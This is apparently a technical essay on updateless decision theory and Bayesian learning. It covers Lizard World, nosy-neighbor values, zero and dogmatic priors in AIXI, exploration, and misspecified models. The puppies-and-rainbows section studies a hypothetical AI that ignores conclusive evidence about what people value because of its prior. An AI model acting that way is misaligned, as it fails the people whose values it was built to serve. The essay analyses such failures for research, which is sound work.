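| Tosses seen | Prior weight of the agent's history | Reward that makes it accept the $100 loss |
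|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 1 | $100 million |
| 10 | about 1 in 1,000 | about $98,000 |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | about $95 |
| 30 | about 1 in a billion | about 9 cents |
| 40 | about 1 in 1.1 trillion | about 0.009 cents |

The first toss proves that the agent isn't in Lizard World, so an updating agent would then give that world no weight. For the updateless agent, each further toss halves the weight of its own history but leaves the weight of Lizard World unchanged. As the tosses accumulate, a smaller reward in Lizard World is enough to change what the agent does at the history it has reached.

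Fair tosses are uninformative, but highly informative evidence has the same effect, because any detailed record is improbable in advance when so many others were possible. Forty tosses is also a short record, and a person who reads a page of text observes a history far less probable than one in a trillion.

### What bounded utility takes back

The table shows how much utility the lizards must provide for one record, and there are about 1.1 trillion records of 40 tosses. If utility has an upper limit, the lizards can't provide that much for all of them.

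Suppose the lizards can never give the agent more than $10,000. Spread evenly over all the records, this is about a millionth of a cent each, which is 10,000 times too little to make the agent accept a $100 loss. The lizards were also short by a factor of 10,000 before the first toss, when they needed $100 million. Dividing the reward among the records cancels the effect of the tosses, so the comparison again depends on the original odds of one in a million.

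The lizards could concentrate their money instead. At the price in the last row, $10,000 buys about 110 million records, or one in every 10,000. We can put a general limit on this. Let c(h) be the expected utility that the agent gives up on Earth at history h, compared with the best act for its own branch. Let ε be the prior weight of Lizard World and M the most that its inhabitants can pay. The agent could have chosen the locally best act everywhere, so its actual policy must be at least as good under the prior, which means that

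Σ_h P(h) · c(h) ≤ ε · M

In the example, the right-hand side is one cent, so before the tosses the agent expects to lose at most one cent on Earth because of the lizards, however many tosses it will see.

Diffractor's *UDT1.01* derives a related limit. Suppose that each of the agent's possible acts shifts the probability of some early event by an amount that doesn't depend on its other acts. The sizes of these shifts can't add up to more than one, or some policy would push the probability above one or below zero. As a rule of thumb, the agent acts for the sake of the early event at a given history only if its act there shifts the event's probability by more than the probability of reaching that history. The probabilities of all such histories therefore sum to less than one, so the agent should expect to defer to its earlier self at most about once. Diffractor's underlying idea is that a belief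 no evidence can refute should have only a bounded effect on what the agent does.

The limit is a good reason to doubt that a tiny weight on Lizard World must ruin everything the agent does. But it is an average over the histories the agent might have reached, so it does not protect an agent that has reached one of the 110 million bought records. That agent accepts the $100 loss, and would do so again on every later occasion for which the lizards had paid.

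It also only restores the original odds, which may have been bad. Suppose the lizards pay their full reward only if the agent picks the worse act after every possible record. With a prior weight of one in a million, they again have to offer more than $100 million. With a weight of one half, as in Demski's example, anything over $100 is enough. The agent then takes the loss however the coin lands and however many times it is tossed.

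### Puppies and rainbows

The lizards influence the agent through what they would pay, but a branch can have the same influence through what the agent values. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) shows this with an AI whose designers have narrowed human values down to two possibilities, puppies and rainbows, which they consider equally likely. Within three seconds of being switched on, the AI will have seen enough of people to know which is right.

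In puppy-world, filling the universe with puppies scores 90 and filling it with rainbows scores 0. In rainbow-world, rainbows score 100 and puppies score 0. (Puppies are harder to make in bulk.) The AI is updateless, so it compares complete policies by the prior. In the second version of the problem, each hypothesis values its favourite thing just as much in the other world as in its own:

| Policy | Each hypothesis values only its own world | Each also values the other world |
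|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whichever people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make whichever people do not value | 0 | 95 |

In the first version, the AI does what its designers hoped. It makes puppies in puppy-world and rainbows in rainbow-world, even though it never changes its weights. In the second version, it makes rainbows everywhere, even in puppy-world, where it has conclusive evidence that people love puppies. Under the rainbow hypothesis, that policy now scores 200, 100 for each world, and half of 200 is more than the 95 the AI would get by matching the evidence.

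Diffractor named such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". Demski argues that they can be coherent even though a utility function scores a world by the facts in that world, because those facts can include facts about another world. For example, somebody in puppy-world might run a detailed simulation of rainbow-world, and a utility function could count the rainbows in it. Even the simulation may be unnecessary, because mathematical structures include a description of both worlds. Someone who cares about the patterns in Conway's Game of Life, a simple mathematical grid of cells, whether or not any computer is running them, already has values of this kind.

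A hypothesis can determine what the agent does in both worlds even if it gives less weight to one of them. Suppose that under the rainbow hypothesis, rainbows in puppy-world are worth a fraction t of what they are worth in rainbow-world. Always making rainbows is then worth 50 + 50t, which beats 95 when t is above 0.9. With Demski's numbers, only a very nosy hypothesis can have this effect. But the threshold is the ratio of the puppy score to the rainbow score, 90 to 100, so if puppies scored 10, a t above 0.1 would be enough.

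In the comments, one reader argued that always making rainbows is right because, if both hypotheses care about both worlds equally, it doesn't matter which world is actual, and the AI should make whichever takes fewer resources. Demski agreed for the case where "half puppies, half rainbows" best describes what people want. He disagreed where it describes people's uncertainty about values they have but can't yet articulate. Always making rainbows then risks an avoidable catastrophe, since there is an even chance that people get nothing they care about.

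The reader replied that the distinction makes no difference once both hypotheses are fully nosy, which partly persuaded Demski. He granted that the argument for tying an AI's values to ours seems to depend on the assumption that our values aren't nosy. He also described his reasoning as somewhat frequentist, because he supposes there is a true set of values and looks for a method that does acceptably whatever those values are.

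Neither policy is better under both hypotheses. If people value rainbows, always making rainbows scores 200 and matching the evidence scores 100. If they value puppies, the scores are 0 and 90. Someone who prefers matching gives up five points of expected value to avoid an even chance of scoring nothing. Many people would want to make that trade, but an agent that maximises this expected utility under this prior can't.

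Another reader suggested telling the AI to satisfy the values it observes and ignore other worlds. Similarly, one could give every nosy hypothesis a probability of zero. Demski resists this because human values may be nosy, and he would rather have the hypotheses bargain.

### Dai's apples

In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Dai asked whether any of this is specific to updateless agents. His example was an ordinary Bayesian who thinks it quite likely that a god who otherwise never intervenes will reward people after death for not eating apples, and who therefore avoids apples for life. Dai couldn't see how this differed in principle from refusing to pay Omega for the sake of a reward in another branch. He also wondered why good priors, which would presumably give such gods very low probabilities, wouldn't deal with both cases.

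Demski answered that updateless agents face Dai's problem and the lizard problem as well, and that the lizard problem is harder to treat. He listed three remedies for hypotheses about heaven and hell, and argued that none of them works on lizards:

| Remedy for an updating agent | Why it fails against Lizard World |
|---|---|
| Each hypothesis about heaven or hell comes with likelihoods, so evidence can raise or lower its probability | The likelihoods make no difference, because only the prior probability counts |
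| A prior that favours simplicity will mostly give such hypotheses sensible likelihoods, or else penalise them for being complicated | Simplicity doesn't particularly count against worlds of this kind |
| People can correct the agent's estimates of value directly, and so teach it sensible expectations | Corrections don't reduce the prior weight of the troublesome worlds |

The second row might seem too pessimistic, since a hypothesis that singles out behaviour on Earth has to describe Earth. Demski responds that the lizards could reward good conduct in a great many worlds at once, without mentioning Earth. If utility is bounded, this reduces the share of the reward that depends on Earth, but it need not if the lizards reward only those who refuse in every world.

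The first remedy helps Dai's Bayesian less than Demski suggests, because it works only for gods who are expected to leave some trace. If a god never intervenes before death, the observations would be the same as if there were no god. The likelihoods are therefore equal, and a Bayesian who starts at 30% will stay there whatever evidence they see in this life.

Dai's case and Demski's still differ. The Bayesian avoids apples because, for all they know, the god exists. The updateless agent on Earth has ample evidence and has correctly ruled out Lizard World, but it can't use that evidence to change how much weight the lizards get in its decisions. An apple-hating god who leaves traces poses no special problem for the updateless agent, because that god responds to the agent's actions in the same world where they happen. The agent can plan to eat apples wherever the traces don't appear.

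Dai also suspected that the problem is more about philosophy than learning, because working out what our priors should be is a philosophical project. A better prior would help. With a small enough weight on the lizards and a limit on what they can pay, the agent expects to lose almost nothing. But whoever builds the agent has to get those weights right in advance, and people use a broad prior when they don't know enough to do that.

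### Reasons the prior endorses

Demski has an imagined Bayesian critic make the best defence of the updateless agent. The critic argues that the agent departs from the best play within its own branch only when it has a good reason to. Paying Omega for the hundredth time has a positive expected value under the prior, and so does obeying sufficiently generous lizards. A rule that made the agent learn in such cases would make it ignore those reasons. An agent that updates also has an incentive to rewrite itself so that it stops updating. A prior that ruled out links between branches would be wrong unless reality excludes them, and Demski concedes for the sake of argument that it doesn't.

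Demski accepts that if you trust the prior, being updateless is optimal in every case where updating is, and in some where updating isn't. He objects that a "prior reason" is not the same as a "good reason". Counterfactual mugging stipulates that the coin is fair, but no one has stipulated a probability for Lizard World, so the weight a real agent gives it reflects only the agent's early ignorance.

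The critic replies that an agent has nothing better to trust than its prior. The prior is the most accurate description of the world the agent can give, and if the agent ranks possible beliefs by how well they would guide its later decisions, it ranks its own highest. Demski points out that this holds only for alternatives the agent can write down in full. Alice can think that Bob's probabilities are better than hers because he has seen more, or that her own will be better next year, without being able to say what those probabilities are.

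The critic answers that Alice can treat what she learns about Bob's beliefs as evidence, and that a policy can already prescribe a response to each thing he might say. Demski replies that Alice's present beliefs would then have to contain every way that Bob's might turn out. If Bob's beliefs are as large and detailed as her own, they may not fit inside hers.

The defence is sound but limited, since it follows almost directly from the definition of an updateless agent. If an agent maximises expected utility under a prior, its acts will be optimal under that prior, whether the prior is sensible or absurd. Belot similarly complains that Bayesians must be certain of their own success, a certainty that also comes from using the prior to evaluate itself.

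Demski also questions whether an updateless agent would stay updateless. He knows of no theorem showing that it would keep its decision rule, and he suspects that with a broad prior it would rewrite itself. He reasons that if he can see that it has trouble learning, a rational agent can see this too. But obeying the lizards is not a mistake according to that prior, so the agent would need some other standard to recognise the trouble Demski sees.

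## Zero probabilities and dogmatic priors

The lizards influence an updateless agent because its prior gives them some weight. A prior can also be wrong by giving no weight to something true, and updating does not correct that error.

### Why zero stays at zero

By Bayes' theorem, evidence E changes the probability of a hypothesis H to

P(H | E) = P(H) · P(E | H) / P(E)

If P(H) is zero and P(E) is positive, the right-hand side of Bayes' theorem is zero, however much better H explains the evidence than its rivals. Later evidence can't raise the probability of H, because each update multiplies zero again. Certainty has the same effect, because an agent that gives H a probability of one gives "not H" a probability of zero.

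An agent that is certain a coin is fair sees it land heads 1,000 times in a row. The agent had given this run a probability of about 1 in 10^301, which is positive, so it can condition on the run as usual. Every bias other than 1/2 had prior probability zero and still has probability zero after the update, so the agent's forecast of heads on the next toss is 0.5. If someone offers it either $5 for certain or $8 if the next toss lands heads, it takes the $5, because it values the bet at $4.

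An updateless agent with this prior also takes the $5. It gives weight only to worlds where the coin is fair, so a policy of switching to the bet after a long run of heads scores lower than always taking the $5. Payoffs in one branch don't depend on what the agent does in another, so the updateless agent chooses as the updating agent does, and no run of heads would move either of them to the bet.

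Many zeros do much less damage. The earlier agent that spread its probability evenly over all biases gave zero to exactly 0.65, but it could still concentrate its probability on a small range around 0.65. The agent that is certain the coin is fair can't do this, because it gives that whole range zero probability.

Updating can also create zero probabilities. Suppose an agent in counterfactual mugging conditions on "the coin landed tails" when it learned only that Omega said so. If Omega then admits it misspoke, the agent can't raise the probability of heads above zero by conditioning. An updateless agent's evaluation prior contains only the zeros it started with.

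A designer may want an AI to hold a belief that no evidence can change. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) gives the example of a designer who believes that people never reward an AI assistant for sharing a certain document. The designer wants the assistant never to share it, but to keep learning about everything else. An infinitely strong prior against sharing prevents the assistant from ever doing so. With a strong but finite prior, the assistant keeps a small chance of sharing the document, and the expected number of violations grows without limit, though only logarithmically with the time horizon. However, if the designer is wrong about what people want, an assistant with the infinitely strong prior will never learn of the mistake.

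### Observations that had probability zero

So far the evidence has had positive probability. Now suppose an agent is certain that a coin has two heads, and it lands tails. To update its probability for a hypothesis H with the ratio formula, the agent would have to divide P(H and tails) by P(tails), but both are zero. The merging theorem doesn't cover this case, because it only describes what happens with probability one, and this agent gave probability one to never seeing tails.

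An agent can often avoid such null histories. If each observation comes from a finite list, there are countably many finite histories, and a prior can give every one of them positive probability. An agent that meets a null history in this setting has ruled out a history it didn't need to. If observations are exact real numbers, such as a temperature to infinitely many decimal places, some null histories are unavoidable.

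Karl Popper suggested reversing the usual order of definition. A Popper function takes conditional probabilities as basic. It assigns a value P(A | B) to every pair of propositions, and the ordinary probability of A is its probability given a tautology. Contradictions aside, the probabilities given any B must obey the usual rules and give B itself probability one. They must also satisfy

P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) · P(B | C)

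When P(B | C) is positive, we can divide by it and recover the ratio formula. When it is zero, the equation becomes 0 = x · 0, which holds for any x. The agent can therefore have a definite opinion about what to believe if B happens, even though it gives B probability zero under C.

If there are finitely many possibilities, we can picture a Popper function as a ranked list of priors. The agent uses the first prior on the list that gives its evidence positive probability. Suppose the first prior gives probability 1 to a two-headed coin, and the second gives 80% to a two-tailed coin and 20% to a fair one. If the coin lands tails, the agent conditions the second prior on tails. The two-tailed coin gets 0.8 and the fair coin 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.1, which rescale to 8/9 and 1/9. The agent's forecast of tails on the next toss is 8/9 + 1/9 × 1/2 = 17/18, or about 94%. The fair coin's probability has risen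 from zero to 1/9, which Bayes' theorem rules out only when the evidence has positive prior probability.

The backup is an extra part of the agent's prior that the agent's ordinary probabilities do not determine. Suppose a second agent is equally certain of a two-headed coin, but its backup gives 20% to the two-tailed coin and 80% to the fair one. After tails, its forecast of tails on the next toss is 2/3. Although the total variation distance between the two agents was zero before the first toss, their forecasts now differ by 28 percentage points. Further tosses will bring their forecasts together again, since their backups agree about what is possible.

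### A bill for any amount

A Popper function can't guide an updateless agent in the same way, because the updateless sum contains no conditional probabilities. A history of probability zero adds nothing to that sum, whatever the agent does there. After the supposedly two-headed coin lands tails, guessing heads, guessing tails and destroying the prize money all score the same.

The ranked list of priors could break such ties. The agent would compare policies by its first prior and consult the backup only when they came out equal, so it would guess tails after seeing tails. But a cross-branch payoff can remove the tie, and then the agent would not consult the backup.

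Suppose that an updateless agent is certain that Omega's coin will land heads. It lands tails, and Omega asks for c dollars instead of $100. By the agent's prior, a policy of paying is worth

1 × $10,000 − 0 × $c = $10,000

and refusing is worth nothing. The agent therefore pays, whether Omega asks for $100 or for everything it owns. The prize on heads could be one cent and the agent would still pay. Its exchange rate between the branches, the odds of heads against tails, is one divided by zero. The limit on expected losses from the lizard example gives no protection either, because it multiplies each loss by the probability of the history where the loss occurs.

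An updating agent refuses. To do so, it only has to give tails a probability of one given that the coin landed tails, and every Popper function does that. Before the toss, an updating agent with the same false certainty would also sign a contract that paid it one cent on heads and cost it everything on tails, but someone would have to offer it the contract by then. The updateless agent behaves as if it had already signed every contract of this kind, including those it first hears of after the toss.

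### What trembles repair

Game theorists face a similar problem when they ask what would happen after a move that a player is certain not to make. Reinhard Selten addressed this by supposing that the player's hand might tremble, so that every move has some small probability. Theorists solve the game with the trembles included, then let the probability of a tremble shrink towards zero.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent might play a prisoner's dilemma against its twin, where each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the agent is certain that both will cooperate, it assigns probability zero to its own defection. But it has to know how the twin would respond to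 a defection before it can conclude that cooperating is best.

Suppose a tremble gives "both defect" a small probability ε and "both cooperate" the rest. However small ε is, the twin defects with probability one given that the agent defects, so the agent should cooperate. We could instead give ε to "the agent defects and the twin cooperates". The prior has the same limit as ε goes to zero, but now defecting looks best. A tremble is therefore an additional belief, like a backup prior.

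For an updateless agent, trembles fix the ties but not the unlimited payment. Mix its prior with a small weight ε on a backup. In a problem without cross-branch payoffs, ε multiplies the score of every act at a formerly null history, so it has no effect on which act is best, and the answer survives as ε shrinks. In Omega's game, an agent that gives tails a probability of ε pays any bill up to

$10,000 × (1 − ε) / ε

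which grows without limit as ε shrinks. The bill has a ceiling only if the agent stops at some positive ε, which means replacing the zero with a small number for good.

### The road not taken

A prior can also prevent learning without ruling anything out. Suppose an agent can take one of two roads every day. The old road gives it a reward of 0.4 a day. The new road is either safe, with a reward of 1 a day, or deadly, in which case the agent gets 0 every day from its first step onwards. The agent thinks the new road has a 10% chance of being safe. Trying it is worth an average of 0.1 a day over a long life, so the agent stays on the old road.

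Suppose the new road is safe. After 1,000 days on the old road, the agent still thinks the new road is 90% likely to be deadly, because everything it has observed had probability one under both hypotheses. A second agent starts with a 50% probability that the new road is deadly, tries it on the first day and earns 1 a day from then on. Both agents followed the rules of Bayesian reasoning, and they agreed from the start about which events were possible.

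The first agent has a dogmatic prior, one so confident that the evidence the agent will actually gather can't change the behaviour it recommends. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how to build such a prior for almost any behaviour. They studied AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter designed to cope with any environment a computer could simulate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior, though AIXI doesn't earn the highest reward in every environment. AIXI uses Solomonoff's prior, which favours simpler environments. Which environments count as simple depends on the programming language used to describe them, and Leike and Hutter choose the language so that the prior becomes dogmatic.

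They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let ξ be an ordinary prior of this kind, averaged into a single environment, and let π be any policy that a computer could follow. They define another environment, ν, that behaves exactly like ξ for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. Their dogmatic prior mixes the two, with ν and ξ in the ratio 1 to ε for some small ε. The argument then runs as follows:

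1. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every history the same probability. Their weights therefore stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε).
2. Both environments agree about how well π will do. Suppose that this value is above ε.
3. Deviating earns nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.
4. The agent therefore follows π at the next step, and the same reasoning applies again.

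With ε = 0.1, the agent is 91% confident that deviating from π leads to hell, so deviating can't be worth more than 0.091 to it, even if it would earn the maximum reward under ξ. The agent will therefore follow π as long as it expects to earn more than 0.1 by doing so.

A dogmatic prior can make an agent perform very badly. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. An agent with the matching dogmatic prior would keep following π and do worse than one that guessed at random. Leike and Hutter also show that AIXI with a dogmatic prior, though optimal by that prior, can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on a standard measure of intelligence computed with a different prior.

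*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) sensibly argues that if a designer gives an agent a prior, that prior is part of what we are testing, so we should judge the agent's policy by the designer's beliefs or a third party's.

### Why the merging theorem does not help

The dogmatic prior gives every computable environment at least ε/2 of the weight it had under ξ, which is a twentieth when ε is 0.1. So for any fixed way of acting, every event that has probability zero under the dogmatic prior also has probability zero under ξ, which satisfies the theorem's main condition. If an agent with prior ξ and a dogmatic agent watched the same person act and saw the results, the first would be certain that the second's forecasts would merge with its own.

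But the theorem assumes a shared stream of data, and here each agent's actions determine what it sees. The two agents take different roads on the first day. Even if both stayed on the old road, merging wouldn't settle their disagreement about the new one. They would make identical forecasts about the old road, but one would still give the new road a 10% chance of being safe and the other 50%, because they would never observe what happens on it.

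Leike and Hutter make the same distinction for AIXI. It learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, but it generally doesn't learn the value of actions it never takes. *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* traces the difficulty of proving AIXI optimal to this difference between acting and predicting.

There are important exceptions. The threat of a long stay in hell can't deter an agent that cares only about its next reward, and Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction with so short a horizon. A Bayesian agent also comes to act optimally if its effective planning horizon keeps growing and it rules out hell from the start by considering only ergodic environments, roughly those where no mistake is permanent.

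We can't simply call the dogmatic agent irrational for not looking. Good's theorem covers only free evidence, and the agent might die getting evidence about the new road. If most new roads really were deadly, staying on the old one would be wise. Some of these fears also can't be tested, as Dai's apple example showed.

### Recent work on self-confirming beliefs

Meulemans and colleagues show that, for any environment with several agents and any set of deterministic policies for them, there are beliefs that make each agent's policy its best response and that nothing the agent sees will ever contradict. It is enough for each agent to expect catastrophe from every alternative. The result holds for both ordinary agents and agents that predict their own actions. It doesn't show that agents are likely to hold such beliefs, but it does mean that we can't infer good behaviour from accurate forecasts.

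They also give an example in which no one fears a catastrophe. Two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each gives a probability of α to its opponent's being an exact copy, in which case the two always act alike. Otherwise the opponent's policy comes from a separate draw. Let m be the prior probability that a policy drawn in this way always defects against a defector. If both keep defecting, "my opponent is a copy" gains on most of its rivals, but "my opponent is a different agent that always defects" fits the record equally well. The odds in favour of a copy level off at

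α / [(1 − α) · m]

The agents start to cooperate only if these odds exceed one. With m = 0.1, this requires α to be above 1/11. If α is 0.2, they defect for some time and then cooperate forever. If α is 0.05, the odds stop at about 0.53, and the two copies defect forever. Trying cooperation once would give each agent strong evidence about whether the other is a copy, because a copy would cooperate in the same round, but each agent expects the attempt to leave it worse off.

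*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines another way an agent's actions could undermine its learning. It studies a version of AIXI that uses one distribution to predict both its actions and its observations. Convergence theorems hold with probability one under that distribution, but the agent chooses its actions by planning, so the actions in its real history may not be a typical sample from it. The paper proves that learning can fail in a simple case where an adversary picks the actions. Whether the agent's own planning would ever produce such a sequence is still open.

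The usual remedy for missing data is to make the agent explore. Leike and Hutter point to BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore designed to explore more than its prior recommends. In any computable environment, the average gap between BayesExp's value and the best value still available to it tends to zero. But it has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The gap also closes if the agent falls into a trap where it can't get any more reward, because the best value still available is then zero.

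In the discussion of *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, a commenter argues that forced exploration wouldn't fix a bad prior. Suppose we force the agent to try the new road during its first 100 days. Its prior may give most of its weight to a world where the road is safe for 100 days and deadly afterwards, and 100 safe days are no evidence against that world. An agent with a good prior would explore sensibly without being forced.

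*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) instead proposes an agent that sometimes hands control to a mentor, who does the exploring, and otherwise maximises expected reward. The expected number of exploratory steps in the first T grows no faster than T^(2/3) · log T, so their share of the total shrinks to zero. This seems a better remedy for a fear of hell than random exploration, provided that some mentor knows which actions are safe. If every mentor shares the agent's fear, none of them will try the actions it avoids.

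### If a neighbour crosses safely

Now suppose the agent can watch a neighbour take the new road before it chooses. If the road is safe, the neighbour crosses unharmed, and the agent then knows it is safe. An updateless agent can plan to switch to the new road if this happens. If its prior gives "safe" a probability of 10%, this policy has an expected value of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46 a day, compared with 0.4 for always taking the old road.

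We can also add a link between the branches. If the road is deadly, a predictor pays 0.1 a day to any agent that would have stayed on the old road even after watching a safe crossing. Staying is now worth 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.49, so an updateless agent stays. The table shows what each agent does when the new road is in fact safe:

| Prior probability that the road is safe | What the agent sees | Updating agent | Updateless agent, no link | Updateless agent, with the link |
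|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No crossing | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| 10% | A safe crossing | Switches | Switches | Stays |
| 0% | A safe crossing | Depends on its backup beliefs | Every act ties | Stays |

An agent with no crossings to watch can't learn because it lacks data, which a mentor or an observant neighbour could supply. An updateless agent with the link and a 10% prior on the safe world has the data and correctly becomes certain that the road is safe. But it still gives the deadly world nine times the weight of the safe one, and more crossings would not change this. It would switch only if the predictor paid less than about 0.067 a day. With a prior of zero, any payment would keep it on the old road.

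If the agent only hears about the crossing from someone who might be lying, the report has positive probability, so every agent can condition on it. But a prior of zero stays zero when multiplied by any likelihood, so an agent that was certain the road is deadly concludes that the report is false, however many people confirm it, as long as it thinks they could all be lying.

Demski compares the missing data with the fixed weights in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. People who study how agents learn by exploring often assume the world contains no deadly traps, although they know it contains some, because exploring may not be rational in a world that could have them. He suggests that studying how updateless agents learn may similarly require assuming that the links between branches are bounded.

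## When the truth lies outside the prior

A prior is misspecified when it excludes the process that generates the data. For example, an agent that is certain a coin is fair has a misspecified prior if the coin is biased. Most misspecification is harder to spot, because a prior can cover many hypotheses and still leave out the true one. Misspecification is normal in social science. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, report general agreement in that field that "all models in use are wrong".

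An agent with a misspecified prior may never observe a history to which its prior assigns probability zero, so it can keep conditioning. Berk's 1966 theorem describes where its opinions end up.

### The closest hypothesis

Let T be the true distribution of a single observation and H a hypothesis about it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from T to H is

D(T ‖ H) = Σ_y T(y) · log [T(y) / H(y)]

where y runs over the possible observations and "log" is the natural logarithm. It measures how much more probability T gives than H, on average and on a logarithmic scale, to what actually happens. The divergence is zero if H equals T and positive otherwise.

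To see why this quantity matters, compare two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂. When the agent observes y, the logarithm of its odds on H₁ against H₂ rises by log [H₁(y)/H₂(y)]. The average rise under the true distribution is

D(T ‖ H₂) − D(T ‖ H₁)

If the observations are independent draws from T, the total rise grows in proportion to their number, by the law of large numbers. The agent's prior odds only set the starting point, so they soon stop mattering. The agent's credence concentrates on the hypothesis with the smaller divergence, even if it is false.

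Berk proved a general version for independent observations, under some regularity conditions. As *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) states the result, the posterior probability of any open set that contains all the closest hypotheses tends to one. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* extends this kind of result to models with infinitely many parameters. The conditions are needed, and *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013) gives examples in which putting prior weight near the closest hypothesis isn't enough.

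### Agreeing on the wrong coin

In the earlier example, a bag holds two coins, one landing heads 75% of the time and the other 25%. One agent gives them even odds, and another favours the heads-leaning coin by nine to one. Unknown to both agents, someone has swapped in a coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

The true coin's divergence from the heads-leaning hypothesis is about 0.054, and its divergence from the tails-leaning one is about 0.274. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the even-handed agent's odds on the heads-leaning coin are 3^20 to 1, or about 3.5 billion to one, and the other agent's odds are nine times as high. Their probabilities for that hypothesis differ by less than one part in a billion. Both expect heads with probability 0.75, and further tosses will only make them more confident.

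How much this costs depends on the decision. In the $8 guessing game it costs nothing, because both agents guess heads, which is the right guess for this coin. But suppose someone repeatedly offers them either $5 for certain or $8 if the next toss lands heads. They value the bet at $6 and take it. It is worth $4.80, so they make an average of 20 cents less each time than if they had taken the $5.

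Misspecification also slows the agents down. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) make this point in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, using coins of bias 0.2 and 0.8. With the coins used here, the even-handed agent has about a 6% chance of favouring the tails-leaning coin after 50 tosses if the true bias is 0.6, compared with about 1 in 26,000 if the coin is the heads-leaning one.

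Berk's theorem also doesn't guarantee that the closest hypothesis is the most useful one. Suppose the true bias is 0.75, and the prior allows only 0.45 and 0.99. The divergence is about 0.19 to the first and 0.60 to the second. The second is larger because a bias of 0.99 gives tails a probability of 1%, and tails comes up a quarter of the time. The agent therefore becomes certain that the bias is 0.45 and guesses tails, which earns $2 on average in the guessing game. An agent that believed the bias was 0.99 would guess heads and earn $6 on average. Gelman and Shalizi likewise warn that the closest hypotheses may not give the best predictions.

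### A fair coin between two biased hypotheses

Now let the true coin be fair. Its divergence to each hypothesis is about 0.144, so neither is closer. Each toss still multiplies or divides the odds on the heads-leaning coin by three, but now the two are equally likely. The logarithm of the odds therefore follows a symmetric random walk, and the agents' opinions depend only on how far heads are ahead:

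| Heads minus tails | Even-handed agent's probability of the heads-leaning coin | Nine-to-one agent's probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.01 |
| −2 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| −1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| +4 | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.01 |

A symmetric random walk returns to its starting point infinitely often with probability one. Each time it does, the agents return to their priors of 0.5 and 0.9. So the priors never wash out in this case, although both agents update correctly on the same evidence.

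The difference also affects their choices. Whenever tails lead by one, the even-handed agent guesses tails and the other guesses heads, and each values its own guess at $5 and the other agent's at $3. This $2 gap never shrinks. The two agents with Beta priors also sometimes disagreed about a fair coin, but after 1,000 tosses they had only about three cents at stake.

These disagreements become rarer as the tosses continue. In 10,000 tosses, tails lead by exactly one about 80 times on average. Most of the time, both agents are confident in the same wrong coin. After 100 tosses there is a 62% chance that the even-handed agent is over 99.8% sure of one of the two coins, and after 10,000 tosses the chance is 96%. However many tosses it has seen, it will eventually switch to favouring the other coin.

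None of this contradicts the merging theorem. Each agent is certain that their opinions will merge, but both give probability zero to half the tosses landing heads in the long run. They are just as wrong to be confident that they will find the truth. As Gelman and Shalizi point out, an agent whose prior excludes the truth still thinks Doob's theorem applies to it.

A wider prior would solve the problem with the coins. Grünwald and van Ommen note that their version of the problem disappears if the prior covers every bias between the two extremes. In more complicated problems, it is harder to know what to add to the prior.

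### Easy data and a bad regression

The published version of that paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), tests Bayesian inference on linear regression, which models a number Y as a weighted sum of other numbers plus random noise. The candidate models use up to 50 predictors, and a prior spreads probability over how many of them matter. Only the first four affect Y, each with a weight of 0.1.

All the models assume that the noise has the same variance at every data point. In the first experiment this is true, and the variance is 1/40. In the second, a fair coin flip determines whether each point is "easy", with Y and all the predictors exactly zero, or has noise with variance 1/20, which keeps the average variance at 1/40. In both experiments, the closest hypothesis has the four real predictors, the right weights and a noise variance of 1/40.

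Averaged over 30 runs, ordinary Bayesian inference did very well in the first experiment and very badly in the second, even though the easy points added in the second lie exactly where the true relationship puts them. In the second, it favoured models with many useless predictors. According to the 2014 version, its squared error was around three times that of the closest hypothesis until about 100 observations. It also overestimated the accuracy of its predictions. It eventually recovered, but this took longer with 100 candidate predictors than with 50. When the assumption about noise was true, the extra predictors made no difference.

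The trouble comes from mixing hypotheses. With the coin of bias 0.6, an agent that kept 30% of its weight on the tails-leaning coin and 70% on the heads-leaning one would forecast heads with probability 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.6, which is exactly right although both hypotheses are wrong. The agent can't keep those weights for long, because every toss changes its odds by a factor of three. In the regression, the weights stayed mixed for about the first 100 observations. The mixture predicted the easy points very precisely, so it got a better logarithmic score than the closest hypothesis, and conditioning favors whatever does well on that score. But each hypothesis in the mixture was poor, and their average predicted Y poorly at the other points.

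Grünwald and van Ommen call it hypercompression when the mixture predicts the data much better than the closest hypothesis does. Around the 90th observation in one run, the mixture's lead had a probability below e^−30, or about one in ten trillion, under the agent's prior.

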